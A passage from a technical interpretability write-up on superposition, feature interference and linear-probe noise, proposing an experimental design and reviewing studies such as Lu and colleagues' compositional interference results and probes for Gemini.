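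Even weak correlations matter, because 64 features form 2,016 pairs. Suppose all overlaps are equal and positive, every feature varies equally, and any two features have a correlation of only 0.05. The noise variance is then 1 + 63 × 0.05 = 4.15 times its value for independent features, so the noise roughly doubles. With 256 features the factor is 13.75, and the noise is 3.7 times as large. When overlaps share a sign and features occur together, noise eventually grows almost in proportion to the number of features rather than to its square root.

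The interfering features can also be correlated with French itself, which affects the signal. Suppose that 20 features, such as "mentions Paris" and "gives prices in euros", each have an overlap of 0.02 with the French readout. Each is present in 60% of French texts and 10% of others. On average they raise French readings by 20 × 0.02 × 0.6 = 0.24 and other readings by 0.04, which widens the gap between the two groups from 1 to 1.2. If the 20 features are independent of one another within each group, they scatter the French readings by only about 0.04. This interference is constructive because it makes French texts easier to distinguish from others. But an English travel guide to Paris with all 20 features gets a false French reading of 0.4.

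### How training places features that occur together

Elhage and colleagues trained toy networks on pairs of features that were always active together. With two pairs in two dimensions, the features in each pair ended up at right angles. With three pairs in two dimensions, the features in each pair lay side by side. At higher densities, the features in a pair merged into one direction, so the network stored their sum but not their difference. Features that were never active together ended up in opposite directions.

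A larger network had ten dimensions and two groups of ten features, with each group either fully active or inactive. Directions within a group were nearly perpendicular, and the overlaps lay between groups. If the directions in a group are exactly perpendicular, activating all ten causes no interference among them. But those ten directions span the whole space, so the squared overlaps between them and any feature in the other group must add up to 1. With random signs and full strength, the ten active features typically shift that feature's readout by about as much as its own signal would. The noise therefore depends on whether the active features usually occur with the one being read, as well as on how many are active.

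In real text, features co-occur to varying degrees. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues studied this with known features in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, using a setting they call Bag-of-Words Superposition. They took the 10,000 most frequent words in a collection of Wikipedia articles, leaving out words such as "the" and "of". Each input covers 20 consecutive lines or paragraphs and records only whether each word appears in them. An autoencoder with the same design as Elhage and colleagues' network then compresses and rebuilds this list. Because the features are words, the researchers know which ones are active, and the features co-occur as they do in ordinary writing.

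The argument for constructive interference starts from a network without the rectifier. Such a network does best by keeping the d combinations of features along which the data vary most. If the data vary in no more than d independent ways, it reconstructs every feature perfectly, even with more features than dimensions. With all values measured from their averages, a feature with value z and a direction of length r contributes r²z to its own reading in the tied readout. Because reconstruction is perfect, the full reading equals z, so the interference must supply the remaining (1 − r²)z, which is proportional to the signal. If r² = 0.2, the feature supplies one fifth of its own reading, and the features that usually occur with it supply the other four fifths.

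Real text only approximates this condition, but the effect appeared in the trained networks with rectifiers. When Prieto and colleagues activated "Christmas" alone, the network reconstructed it as 0.2 instead of 1. The surrounding words, including "December" and "day", improved the reconstruction in 81% of the validation inputs that contained "Christmas". The network could hardly recover "Beatles" alone, but its reconstruction explained more than half of the word's variance in ordinary contexts. Noise from additional active features could not produce this improvement.

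When "December" and similar words appear without "Christmas", the rectifier and a negative constant suppress the false reading of "Christmas", but the constant also lowers the reading when "Christmas" does appear in an unusual context. Prieto and colleagues also note that interference matches the signal less well on test inputs whose correlations differ from those of the training data.

Weight decay, a common penalty on large weights during training, favors the constructive arrangement. A network that stores m features separately and uses a rectifier to filter the interference needs directions with lengths close to 1, so its squared weights add up to about m. For the projection onto d combinations, they add up to only d. With 10,000 words and 1,000 dimensions, the sums are about 10,000 and 1,000. A tight bottleneck has a similar effect, because it leaves little room for separate directions.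 In the experiments, words with related meanings formed clear clusters at 200 dimensions. The clusters weakened at 800 dimensions and came back when the researchers added weight decay.

Co-occurrence also explained why the directions for the twelve months formed a circle in calendar order. January appears near February and December more often than near August. None of the directions were perpendicular, yet a linear decoder fitted to the activations explained 98% of their variance. With more dimensions, the months moved towards perpendicular directions, while the Roman numerals kept their ordered arrangement. Elhage and colleagues similarly found that co-occurring features were perpendicular if there was room and close together if there was not. In both arrangements, features that often occur together cause little harmful interference.

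However, directions can form a circle for reasons other than co-occurrence. Prieto and colleagues also trained a network to add numbers on a clock-like scale, with every pair of numbers appearing only once. Its directions still formed a circle, because the network used sines and cosines to do the addition.

In the network with 800 dimensions, a linear decoder explained at least half of the variance for the 522 most frequent words. Another 4,073 words reached that level only with the rectifier. The first count may understate how many words a linear probe can detect, because R², the share of variance explained, is low for rare features even when a probe separates them well. It is also uncertain how far the findings apply to language models, which do much more than rebuild their inputs. A small transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, showed the same clusters and month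 circle, but its task was to report which words had appeared so far.

### Overlap weighted by use

Two directions can overlap strongly without ever causing an error, if the two features never occur together. Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, therefore define the effective interference between two features as a product of three factors:

Iᵢⱼ = ρᵢⱼ × πᵢⱼ × Mᵢⱼ

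Here ρᵢⱼ is the inner product of the two directions, πᵢⱼ is the fraction of inputs on which both features are active, and Mᵢⱼ is the average product of their values on those inputs. If two features have an inner product of 0.05 and are active together on 10% of inputs, with M = 4, then ρᵢⱼπᵢⱼMᵢⱼ = 0.02. The result is also 0.02 for two features with an inner product of 0.5 that are active together on 0.1% of inputs, with M = 40. Comparing inner products alone would make the second pair look ten times worse. The full product is the same for both pairs, although the first causes small errors in many readings and the second causes large errors in a few.

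Costa and Tolooshams call a positive value constructive and a negative one destructive, but the words refer only to the squared length of the summed activations, which positive terms increase. A positive value need not help any readout. The measure also differs from the noise variance. Summing Iᵢⱼ over all other features j gives the average product of feature i's value and the interference in its tied reading, which shows whether interference tends to accompany the feature. The noise variance depends instead on how the other features occur with one another, as in the covariance formula.

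The paper applies the measure to the dictionary entries of SAEs. Since an SAE has to estimate each entry's value from activations that contain many others, its readings suffer from interference too. Costa and Tolooshams derive four ways for it to cope:

- Training can make entries that are often active together more nearly perpendicular. When two entries are active on an input, a small training step shrinks their overlap, but the inputs on which they don't meet exert no such direct pressure.
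- A constant can cancel the average interference that an entry receives while it is active. If this average is 0.25, the constant is −0.25. The scatter around the average remains.
- The SAE can scale its reading down. If the entry's own average value is 1 and interference adds 0.25, a factor of 0.8 restores the right average.
- The vector that reads an entry can differ from the direction that writes it. The reading vector can then be nearly perpendicular to the entry's usual companions even if the writing directions overlap.

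A probe on a language model can adjust its constant, its scale and its direction in the same way.

To test the theory, Costa and Tolooshams trained four types of SAE on Pythia-160M, a language model with 768 dimensions at the layer they studied. Each dictionary had 16,384 entries, about 40 of them active at a time. During training, the average squared overlap across the dictionary rose while the squared effective interference fell from its peak, because the overlap had shifted to pairs of entries that were rarely active together. In the SAEs with separate reading and writing vectors, the positive and negative terms totaled 40–50% of the squared length of the reconstructed activations before cancellation and 15–25% after.

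They also varied the number of active entries, k, and the size of the dictionary. If every set of k entries is equally likely, an average pair is active together on a fraction k(k − 1)/(n(n − 1)) of inputs, where n is the number of entries in use. The measured frequencies followed this formula closely. Doubling k from 40 to 80 makes co-occurrence about four times as frequent. But the entries' values shrank as k rose, and in most versions their overlaps did too, so the net interference did not consistently rise or fall. A larger dictionary at the same k spread co-occurrence over more pairs and changed the values and overlaps less than raising k did.

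The missing trend is weak evidence against growth with density, because Costa and Tolooshams trained a new SAE for every setting, so the directions changed along with the density, as in the toy experiments. Net interference can also be small because large positive and negative terms cancel. The dictionaries are also unstable. When the researchers retrained one SAE type (TopK) from a different random start, only about 9% of the entries had a close match in the other dictionary. Costa and Tolooshams present these runs as an illustration and do not claim a general law.

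### A second prediction: common and rare combinations

Noise should therefore grow with √k when the added features have no particular relation to one another or to the feature being read. If training has made the features that often occur with French perpendicular to the French direction, or given them overlaps with it that cancel, adding them does not increase the noise. If training has aligned them with French, adding them to a French text can bring the reading closer to its correct value. Suppose a text has 64 active features besides French in 4,096 dimensions. If 60 of them often occur together and their overlaps with French cancel, only the other four contribute noise, and its standard deviation is √(4/4,096) = 0.03 instead of 0.125. A researcher who increases k by adding more ordinary context could therefore easily find no growth in noise, even in a heavily superposed network.

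The second prediction is therefore about inputs with the same number of active features, k. With the weights and readout fixed, interference should cause larger errors on combinations of features that were rare in training than on combinations that were common.

The direction of the errors is predictable too. If the network has aligned French with "mentions Paris" and "prices in euros", the French reading should be too high for an English text with those features and lower than usual for a French text without them. Features that exclude each other should have opposite directions when dimensions are scarce, as they do in the toy networks. If French and English are such a pair, both readings would be lower for a bilingual contract.

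A combination of features can be rare even if each feature is common. This matters because a feature's own frequency can affect its overlaps. Elhage and colleagues changed the frequency of a single feature in the pentagon network. When they made it rarer, the other features' directions moved towards its direction. Once it was about 2.5 times rarer than the others, the pentagon changed into two pairs of opposite directions and the network no longer stored the rare feature. Rare features may therefore have larger overlaps regardless of which features they occur with. A fair comparison uses the same features in both conditions and changes only which of them occur together.

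A probe can also fail on rare combinations without superposition, like the earlier probe whose French examples all came from newspapers. Even if French and "mentions Paris" have perpendicular directions, a probe fitted to ordinary texts will put some weight on the Paris direction when residual noise blurs both, because a mention of Paris is evidence that the text is French. A readout along the French direction avoids this problem if the researcher can find that direction without relying on the same correlation.

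If researchers choose an explanation after seeing the readings, they can use constructive interference to make superposition fit any outcome. They could attribute noise that rises with k to superposition, flat noise to features that often appeared together in training, and falling noise to features that supported one another. They therefore have to sort combinations into common and rare before taking the readings, using counts from the training text or a similar collection, and must not reclassify a combination because the probe did badly on it.

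A stricter test would estimate the overlaps on one set of texts and the covariances from co-occurrence counts. The variance formula would then predict the noise for each new set of texts, and this could be compared with the measured noise. If the formula predicts a difference large enough to stand out from the residual noise, but errors on common and rare combinations scatter equally and show no shift in their average, then overlap with the measured features is not the main source of the probe's errors. Larger errors on the common combinations would contradict the second prediction.

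## How to vary density and context and measure probe noise

Anyone who can run an open language model and record its activations could test both predictions. The design proposed here combines methods that published studies have used for other purposes. It keeps the network and the French readout fixed, varies how many other features a text has or which of them appear together, and measures how far the readings fall from the correct value.

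### The model, the readout and the token

Llama-3.1-8B would be a convenient model because it has 4,096 dimensions and a public SAE dictionary. The Pythia models would also be useful because they come in several widths, and their training corpus, the Pile, is public, so a researcher can count how often two features occurred together in it.

The readout depends heavily on its non-French examples. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with a probe for politicians. If the examples are all names of people, some of them politicians, the probe may detect political content in general. If the negative examples are random words, it may only detect people. Likewise, a French probe trained only on French and English could detect foreign languages in general. The negative examples should therefore include Spanish and Italian text, as well as English text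 about France. Translations of the same sentences are useful because they keep the topic constant.

The researcher then rescales the readout so that it averages 0 on non-French texts and 1 on French texts. If all test texts are in English, the correct reading is always 0, so the error equals the reading, and every active feature is a possible source of interference.

To probe for a property of a whole passage, researchers often average the activations over its tokens. Gurnee and colleagues point out that such an average cannot distinguish a "French" feature from a "French noun" feature. Averaging is also unsuitable for a density test, because it mixes tokens with different numbers of active features and smooths away some of the noise. Reading at one token, such as the full stop that ends a fixed target sentence, is better. These models process text from left to right, so only the full stop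 and the text before it affect the reading.

The layer also has to be chosen before the test. Lu and colleagues choose theirs using a validation set of 10% of the data. Picking the layer where the test texts show the clearest growth in noise would make chance results look like interference.

### Adding attributes to a sentence

The most direct manipulation adds unrelated attributes to a target sentence without making it longer. For example, in "The other letter from the same office says that the rent is due on Friday," replacing "other" with "handwritten" and "same" with "Norwegian" adds two attributes and leaves everything from "says" onwards unchanged. The researcher has to match the length in tokens, because one word may be several tokens. If the probe detects French, "Canadian" would be a bad choice, since Canada often appears in the same texts as French.

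Each version should draw its attributes at random from a large pool, because attributes that all the dense versions share would shift the readings without scattering them.

The number of filled slots ranks the versions by intended density but is only a rough guide to k, the number of active features. Neutral words also have meaning ("other" implies a second letter), so replacing them removes features as well as adding some. One attribute may also activate several features, as "handwritten" could also activate "paper" and "personal message".

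### Changing what the context says

Another way to change density is to keep the target sentence fixed and vary the text before it. Suppose 200 tokens precede the sentence about the rent. In one version they describe an uneventful afternoon in general terms, and in the other they describe a shipwreck, a court case and an election, with names and dates. The target sentence is in the same position both times, so a difference in scatter cannot come from the length of the context. Adding a version without context shows the effect of length alone.

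Lengthening the context alone would be a poor test, because k counts only the features active at the token where the probe reads. As Gurnee and colleagues describe, attention layers move information between token positions, while the other main type of layer processes each token separately. The shipwreck therefore affects the reading at the full stop only if an attention layer has copied information about it there. A longer context might even lower k by removing ambiguity. For example, "bank" alone may activate features for both rivers and money, but perhaps only those for money after a paragraph about loans.

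On average, k may well rise through a text. *Priors in Time* (2025) reports that the number of concepts in language increases over time, and criticises standard SAEs for assuming the same distribution of active entries at every position. But an average over many texts does not show whether k rose at a particular full stop. The researcher can check this by fitting probes for facts from the context, such as whether it mentioned a shipwreck, and applying them at the full stop. A fact that these probes cannot detect should not count towards k, although it might still be represented in a form that a linear probe misses.

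### Exchanging common combinations for rare ones

Testing the prediction about rare combinations requires texts that pair the same features differently. For example, a contract usually has numbered clauses and a recipe usually lists quantities of ingredients. Swapping these features gives a contract that lists quantities of ingredients and a recipe with numbered clauses. Each of the four features still appears once across the two texts, so k and the frequency of each feature stay the same.

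With a Pythia model, the researcher can sort the pairings in advance by their counts in the Pile. Pairings that are rare but unremarkable work best. A recipe that reads like a lease might activate additional features, such as "joke" or "strange text", and so raise k. If the model's prediction loss is much higher on the exchanged texts, they may be activating such features, and the researcher should look for pairings that raise the loss less.

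### Estimating the number of active features

All three manipulations require an estimate of k, and we can get one in two practical ways. The simpler is to list the attributes of each text. Garg and colleagues define feature values as depending only on the text, so a person or another language model can label the features without access to the activations. Errors in the probe therefore cannot affect the count.

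Such a list will always be incomplete. Missing features that are equally common at all densities only raise the intercept of the regression, but missing features that occur with the listed ones steepen the slope. If every listed attribute activates four features, the variance rises by 4/d per attribute instead of 1/d. The slope can then show that noise grows, but its size cannot confirm the random-direction formula. Counting errors flatten the slope. If the true counts have a standard deviation of 25 and independent counting errors have the same standard deviation, the estimated slope will be half the true slope.

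The alternative is to count the active entries of an SAE, which can include features nobody thought to list. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three SAEs on the language model Claude 3 Sonnet, with about 1, 4 and 34 million entries. In each SAE, fewer than 300 entries were active per token on average. The model's width is not public, but 300 features of strength 1 with random directions in 4,096 dimensions would cause interference with a standard deviation of 0.27. The SAEs' reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance of the activations, so the count missed any features in the remaining variance (up to 35%), and these would look like residual noise.

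TopK SAEs cannot measure density, because they keep a fixed number of the largest coefficients and set the rest to zero. The one in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* keeps 32 for any input, so it would give the same count for "Yes." as for a dense contract clause. Probe noise can't be regressed on a count that never varies.

Other designs let the number of active entries vary. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) fixes only the average over a batch of inputs, so complex inputs get more active entries than simple ones. In a JumpReLU dictionary, an entry is active when its value exceeds a threshold. *ContextBench* (2025) describes two public dictionaries that could be used here. One is a JumpReLU dictionary with 16,384 entries for Gemma-2-2B. The other has about 131,000 entries for Llama-3.1-8B and was trained as a TopK SAE but uses thresholds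 after training. Before using either, the researcher should confirm that the number of active entries varies from token to token.

An SAE whose number of active entries varies by input does not necessarily measure how many features are active. *AdaptiveK* (2025) estimates a text's complexity with a linear probe and sets the number of active entries from that estimate, so finding more entries on complex texts would only confirm how the SAE was built. *SoftSAE* (2026) is more promising because it learns during training how many entries to use for each input, and the learned number correlates closely with textual complexity.

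The average count also affects which directions the SAE learns. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) shows that a badly chosen average makes an SAE mix correlated features. One of its toy datasets had five perpendicular features, with two active on average. An SAE started from the correct solution but allowed only 1.8 active entries moved away from that solution during training. One feature tended to occur with each of the other four, and the entries for those four all absorbed part of it. When that feature instead tended to be absent if the others were present, the entries absorbed a negative part of it.

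When an SAE is allowed too few active entries, training it to reduce reconstruction error favors the wrong directions, so a low error doesn't show that the directions are correct. With 50 features, 11 of them active on average, an SAE limited to 5 active entries had a mean squared error of 2.73, while a dictionary with the correct directions and the same limit had an error of 4.88. Allowing too many active entries also caused mixing, but many entries were still correct, whereas allowing too few affected every entry.

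Chanin and Garriga-Alonso look for a suitable average number of active SAE entries in a real model by measuring how strongly the dictionary directions overlap, since entries that mix features resemble one another. In Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, the overlap rose steeply when the average fell below about 200, and simple probes built from the SAE entries worked best near that point. Many public SAEs have averages below 100. The overlap measure is better at ruling out averages that are far too low than at finding the best one, because some of its curves are nearly flat over a wide range.

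These errors matter most for the exchange of common and rare combinations. If the entry for "contract" has absorbed part of "numbered clauses", an ordinary contract may activate only one entry where a recipe with numbered clauses activates two. The common combinations would look sparser even though k is the same. The researcher should use one dictionary throughout, since the same token may have 60 active entries in one dictionary and 200 in another. The researcher should also check that the SAE count and the list of attributes rank the texts in roughly the same order.

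### Regressing the error on k and on computed interference

The basic analysis regresses the squared error of each reading on k, the number of active features. For random directions and features of strength 1, the expected squared error is the residual variance plus k/d, where d is the number of dimensions, so with 4,096 dimensions the slope should be 0.00024 per feature. Squared errors also include any drift in the average reading, so the researcher should report the average reading at each density and repeat the regression after subtracting it. Squared errors are better than R², AUC or readings from normalised activations, all of which can hide growth in the noise.

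A positive slope shows that dense texts have noisier readings, but interference is only one possible reason. A sentence with many attributes may be awkward, and the network may process awkward sentences less consistently. A stronger test is to compute the interference for each text and compare it with the probe's error on that text.

To compute the interference for a text, the researcher first uses separate calibration texts to measure how much each attribute shifts the French reading. This shift estimates the overlap between the French readout and whatever directions the attribute activates. The computed interference for a new text is the sum of the shifts for its attributes. If "handwritten" shifts the reading by 0.02, "Norwegian" by −0.01 and "tax office" by 0.03, the reading for a letter with all three should be 0.04 too high. Regressing the squared error on the square of this sum should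 give a slope of 1 if the measured shifts are exact and independent of the remaining noise. Regressing the error itself on the sum should also give a slope of 1, and it uses the sign of the error as well as its size.

Computed interference provides a stronger test because it predicts which texts the probe will misread and in which direction. Two letters with twelve attributes each have the same k, but one set of shifts may add up to 0.08 and the other to −0.05. General awkwardness gives no reason to expect the first reading to be too high and the second too low. If k still has an effect after the regression controls for computed interference, then noise from features outside the list or from some other source must also grow with density.

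The calculation must not use the activations it is meant to predict. If we multiply each active SAE entry on a test text by its overlap with the French readout and add up the results, the sum is, apart from a constant, the French reading of the SAE's reconstruction of those same activations. A good reconstruction resembles the original, so the two readings will agree whatever caused the error. Even a dictionary with meaningless directions might do well. Shi and colleagues review experiments in which SAEs with parts frozen at their random starting values, or kept close to them, scored 0.87 on a measure of interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained SAEs.

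Lu and colleagues avoid this circularity in their study of factual errors. They represent the fact "capital of Spain" by the activations for the English phrase, and Spanish by the directions along which activations for Spanish texts vary most. Neither step requires the Spanish sentence they want to make a prediction about. They also found that clusters of activations, grouped by prompt type and task, dominated the angles between vectors, so they subtract each cluster's average first. The same precaution makes sense for any feature directions estimated from several kinds of text.

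Their score would need two changes for a density test. For each feature in a combination, it sums the absolute cosines with the other features and divides by the number of features, k. It then takes the largest result. The division is meant to remove the effect of k, and the absolute values prevent contributions of opposite sign from cancelling. To predict probe noise, the score would need to sum the signed cosines without dividing by k.

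### Controls

Random readout vectors, which should have the same length as the French readout, show whether the manipulation worked. A random vector overlaps slightly with nearly all feature directions, even in a network without superposition, so its readings should scatter more when more features are active. If hundreds of them show no growth, the added attributes probably never reached the token, and flat French readings are not evidence about superposition. If the random readings spread out but the French readings do not, the French readout is somehow protected from interference, for instance because it is perpendicular to the directions of the added features. Under random superposition, both should spread out at about the same rate.

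Neutral filler controls for the effects of length and editing. In the attribute test, some versions should replace one neutral word with another, such as "other" with "usual". If these changes scatter the readings as much as adding attributes does, the scatter comes from rewording rather than density.

The target token should be equally far from the start of the context, paragraph and sentence in every version, so that position isn't another source of variation. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) identifies SAE entries whose activity follows each of these distances. Entries that follow distance from the start of the context appeared throughout the model, while the other two kinds were prominent before layer 10. Entries that are active on a large share of all tokens should also be counted separately, since they add to k almost everywhere and could change with position.

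Comparing only texts with equally long activation vectors would help rule out the possibility that dense texts enlarge every reading simply by producing larger activations, but it would also remove the growth in scatter that superposition predicts. Adding features is itself expected to lengthen the vector. With residual noise of 0.25 in every direction, the expected length rises from about 17.5 at k = 50 to 18.9 at k = 100, and for random directions the scatter of the French readings is proportional to this length.

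It is safer to include French versions of the test texts and divide the scatter by the gap between French and English readings at the same density. If the network has only scaled everything up, the gap grows too and the ratio stays constant. The comparison at equal length is still useful as a second analysis, because any growth in scatter that remains must come from something the random-direction calculation leaves out, such as overlaps that mostly have the same sign.

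Refitting the probe at each density tests whether the growth in noise is avoidable. A probe fitted to plain sentences may overlap with "handwritten" only because its training texts included no handwritten letters. If a probe fitted to dense texts shows no growth, the network allowed a cleaner readout, and the errors came from the choice of training texts. The main test should still keep one readout fixed, because a refitted probe can avoid overlapping with a few dozen listed attributes without losing many dimensions. Refitted probes also need the division by the gap, since fitting shrinks their output more at higher density.

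The researcher can test the predicted dependence on d by comparing models of different widths. The Pythia models that Gurnee and colleagues studied range from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and from 512 to 4,096 dimensions. If the same texts activated the same features at the same strength in the narrowest and widest models, the slope should be eight times as steep in the narrowest. That ratio would be harder to explain by awkward sentences, which give no reason to expect it. But larger models recognise more features in a text, so the researcher should estimate k separately for each model and look for a trend across several widths.

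### How many inputs the test needs

Suppose a researcher compares English texts with 50 active features to English texts with 100, in 4,096 dimensions and with residual noise of 0.25. The variance of the readings rises from 0.0625 + 50/4,096 = 0.0747 to 0.0625 + 100/4,096 = 0.0869, an increase of about 16%.

To see how many texts this takes, assume that the errors follow a normal distribution. The variance measured from n readings then has a relative standard error of about √(2/n), and the logarithm of the ratio of two such variances has a standard error of about 2/√n. An 80% chance of detecting the difference in a two-sided test at the 5% level requires the true logarithm to be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors from zero. The logarithm of 1.163 is 0.151, so

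n = 4 × 2.80² / 0.151² ≈ 1,400 inputs in each group.

The number changes sharply with the assumptions:

| Dimensions | Residual noise | Change in k | Rise in variance | Inputs per group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 0.25 | 50 to 100 | 16% | 1,400 |
| 4,096 | 0.25 | 50 to 200 | 49% | 200 |
| 4,096 | 0.10 | 50 to 100 | 55% | 160 |
| 4,096 | 0.50 | 50 to 100 | 5% | 15,000 |
| 4,096 | 0.25 | 50 to 62 | 4% | 21,000 |
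| 512 | 0.25 | 50 to 100 | 61% | 140 |

A small pilot should therefore measure the residual noise first. It could start with the narrow model, which needs less compute, provided that model's residual noise is not much higher.

These figures are too low if large errors are more common than in a normal distribution, as they would be if most overlaps were tiny and a few were large. The required number of inputs is proportional to the kurtosis minus 1, where kurtosis measures how heavy the tails are and equals 3 for a normal distribution. A kurtosis of 6 would raise the 1,400 inputs to about 3,400. The inputs also have to be independent. Twenty versions of the sentence about the rent share much of their residual noise, so they count as fewer than twenty inputs. Subtracting each target sentence's average reading removes the shared part, and resampling whole target sentences rather than single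 readings keeps the error bars from being too narrow.

The row from 50 to 62 is the most relevant to the attribute test, because a sentence has room for perhaps a dozen extra attributes. If each activates only one feature, comparing variances would take about 42,000 texts in total. The regression on computed interference would take roughly an eighth as many if the researcher uses 24 attributes and includes each one in a random half of the texts, so that a text has twelve on average. A typical overlap between random directions is 1/64, or about 0.016. With about 4,900 calibration texts, the researcher can estimate all 24 overlaps at once, each with a standard error of half that size. These measurement errors lower the expected slope from 1 to 0.8, but about 500 new texts are then enough to detect the slope with 80% power, for a total of about 5,400 texts.

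## What studies of language models have found so far

A limited search of preprints found no study of a language model that measures the number of active features, their overlap with a probe and the probe's error on the same inputs. The search did not cover forum posts or unpublished work, so such a study may exist. The closest studies each measure only part of this. The best evidence is about overlap. Language models make somewhat more mistakes on combinations of concepts whose directions are close together. Making a text longer or adding competing statements can cause much larger failures, but most of these have better explanations than overlapping directions.

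### Overlap and the model's own errors

A decoder can recover overlapping features exactly if it is ideal and there is no noise. Lu and colleagues argue that a real model meets neither condition, so it should fail more often when it has to combine concepts with similar directions. They test this by predicting failures from the directions alone, without running the model on the combination. Their compositional interference score for a set of k directions is

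CI = maxᵢ (1/k) Σⱼ |cos(aᵢ, aⱼ)|

The sum is over the other directions, and k counts only the directions that represent the concepts in question, not everything active on the input.

Dividing by k removes most or all of the effect of feature count from the score, so the score tests the effect of overlap. Suppose every pair of directions has a cosine of 0.1. Going from three features to nine barely changes the score, from 0.2/3 = 0.07 to 0.8/9 = 0.09, but if the signs were random, the typical interference in one feature's reading would double, from 0.14 to 0.28. The printed formula also includes each direction's cosine of 1 with itself, which would make the score fall from 0.40 to 0.20.

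The first experiment used SCAN, an artificial set of commands such as "jump twice" that a network has to translate into actions. Lu and colleagues trained 24 small transformers with 8 to 64 dimensions on 4% to 80% of the distinct commands. They computed a direction for "jump" by averaging the activations at that word over many commands. Within each network, they correlated the score with whether the network got a command exactly right. The correlation was negative in 21 of the 24 networks, as the interference hypothesis predicts, and the three exceptions got at least 99.5% of commands right. The strongest correlation was −0.283, which corresponds to 8% of the variance in correctness.

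Only the SCAN experiment varies the number of concepts much, because its commands differ in length. Longer commands could be harder for many reasons, so Lu and colleagues repeated the analysis among commands of equal length, and most of the trend remained. The trend was weaker for commands with only two concepts, where many failures were miscounts, such as three jumps for "jump twice". Plotting errors against the number of concepts at equal overlap would come closer to a density test, although longer commands usually require longer answers too.

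The correlation did not consistently strengthen as the networks got narrower, even though the narrowest networks should have the most overlap. Of the four widths, the networks with 8 dimensions had the weakest correlation at 4% coverage (−0.067) and the strongest at 64% (−0.181). These two networks got 17% and 95% of commands right, respectively. Because accuracy limits how strong the correlation can be, this is weak evidence in either direction.

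The other experiments used Llama-3.2-3B, a language model with about three billion parameters. One asked two-step questions, such as the birth year of the author of *1984*, and kept only those for which the model could answer each step separately. The direction for each step came from the last token of the corresponding single question. The correlation between the score and a correct answer was −0.210, so the score explained about 4% of the variance. Lu and colleagues also report a correlation of −0.855 for groups of questions with similar scores. Averaging within a group removes most of the variation between individual questions, so this stronger correlation shows that the average trend is regular but doesn't show that the score predicts individual errors well.

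The result on two-step questions depends on subtracting the average activations of each cluster of prompts. Without this correction, the correlation is +0.178, which would mean that overlap helps. Lu and colleagues defend the correction by showing that the expected trend appears when both steps come from a fixed pair of clusters, and that only comparing across clusters hides it. This is a good reason to centre the data, but they identified the clusters by looking at plots, and a different grouping might give a different correlation.

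In the multilingual experiment, the model had to recall facts in ten languages. Lu and colleagues estimated the directions for each language from 8,000 texts. The correlations ranged from −0.081 for Chinese to −0.288 for Dutch, with −0.126 for French. Checking Dutch questions in order of the score would find errors with an average precision of 0.42, compared with 0.22 for a random order. For Korean, the improvement is only from 0.71 to 0.77. They also tried to predict accuracy on whole topics, such as national capitals, with 20 topics per language. The correlation was negative in all eleven languages (including English) but statistically significant at the 5% level in only four.

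Neither experiment on Llama could have detected an effect of the number of active features, even without the division by k, because every two-step question has two directions and every fact in a given language is compared with the same number of language directions.

The results also concern the model's own answers rather than a probe's readings. Later layers can filter interference in ways a fixed vector can't, so interference might harm a probe more than the model. Two concepts can also have similar directions without superposition. "Author of *1984*" and "birth year of George Orwell" have related meanings, and a network might give them similar directions even with spare dimensions. The model may then confuse them because they are similar, for instance by answering the first step instead of the second. Finally, the score uses absolute cosines, so it doesn't distinguish overlap that supports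 a reading from overlap that harms it. Lu and colleagues leave that distinction to future work.

*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) treats each token in a language model's vocabulary as a feature and reports that overlaps between features shrink in proportion to 1/√d, where d is the model's width. Random directions would produce the same rate. In the paper's toy model, the loss was also roughly proportional to the average number of active features. That agrees with a noise variance of k/d but is not strong support for it, because a network that stored no features would show the same proportionality. Every missing feature adds to the loss whenever it is active.

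### Longer texts and the averaging of tokens

The worst probe failure in these studies came from a change in text length. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) built probes that use the activations of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They trained most of the probes only on short prompts and tested them on requests surrounded by a lot of ordinary code. The matching harmless prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

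| Probe | Missed attacks, short prompts | Missed attacks, long prompts | False alarms, long prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, average over all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Linear, highest moving average | 11.4% | 1.7% | 13.6% |
| Attention-weighted average | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Attention-weighted average, also trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Highest attention-weighted average in a ten-token window | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |

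The first two rows use linear probes that are trained in the same way and score every token. They differ only in how they combine the scores. One averages them over the whole prompt. The other keeps a running average, weighted towards the most recent tokens, and reports its highest value. Switching from the first method to the second reduced the share of attacks missed from 99.1% to 1.7%.

Dilution can explain the difference. Suppose an attack request of 1,000 tokens scores 1 at every token, and 899,000 tokens of code score 0. The average is about 0.001, even though the probe scored every token correctly. Kramár and colleagues take maxima because of dilution, and describe the broader problem as a distribution shift between short and long prompts.

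Some of the requests came before the code, which also counts against interference as the main cause. If Gemini processes text from left to right, as the open models in the proposed test do, later code cannot affect the activations at those earlier tokens, so the probe's readings on these requests must have been the same as in a short prompt. Yet the averaging probe missed nearly every attack, so it must have missed nearly all of these too, unless they were a tiny share of the test set.

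The false alarms are harder to interpret. Taking the maximum over more tokens makes it more likely that a harmless one crosses the threshold, even if the noise at each token stays the same. For independent, normally distributed noise, the highest of 1,000 readings averages about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean, and the highest of 900,000 averages about 4.8. The 13.6% of false alarms could therefore come from the number of tokens, from unusual code or from more interference at each token. Comparing the scatter of single-token readings in short and long prompts would separate the first explanation from the other two.

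Training on long prompts also solved most of the problem for the attention-weighted probe, but it took 22 times as much compute to train. This result is consistent with distribution shift, but the retrained probe could also have learned to avoid overlap with features that are common in code. Both explanations could be true, because unfamiliar text may activate features that the probe did not learn to avoid in its original training.

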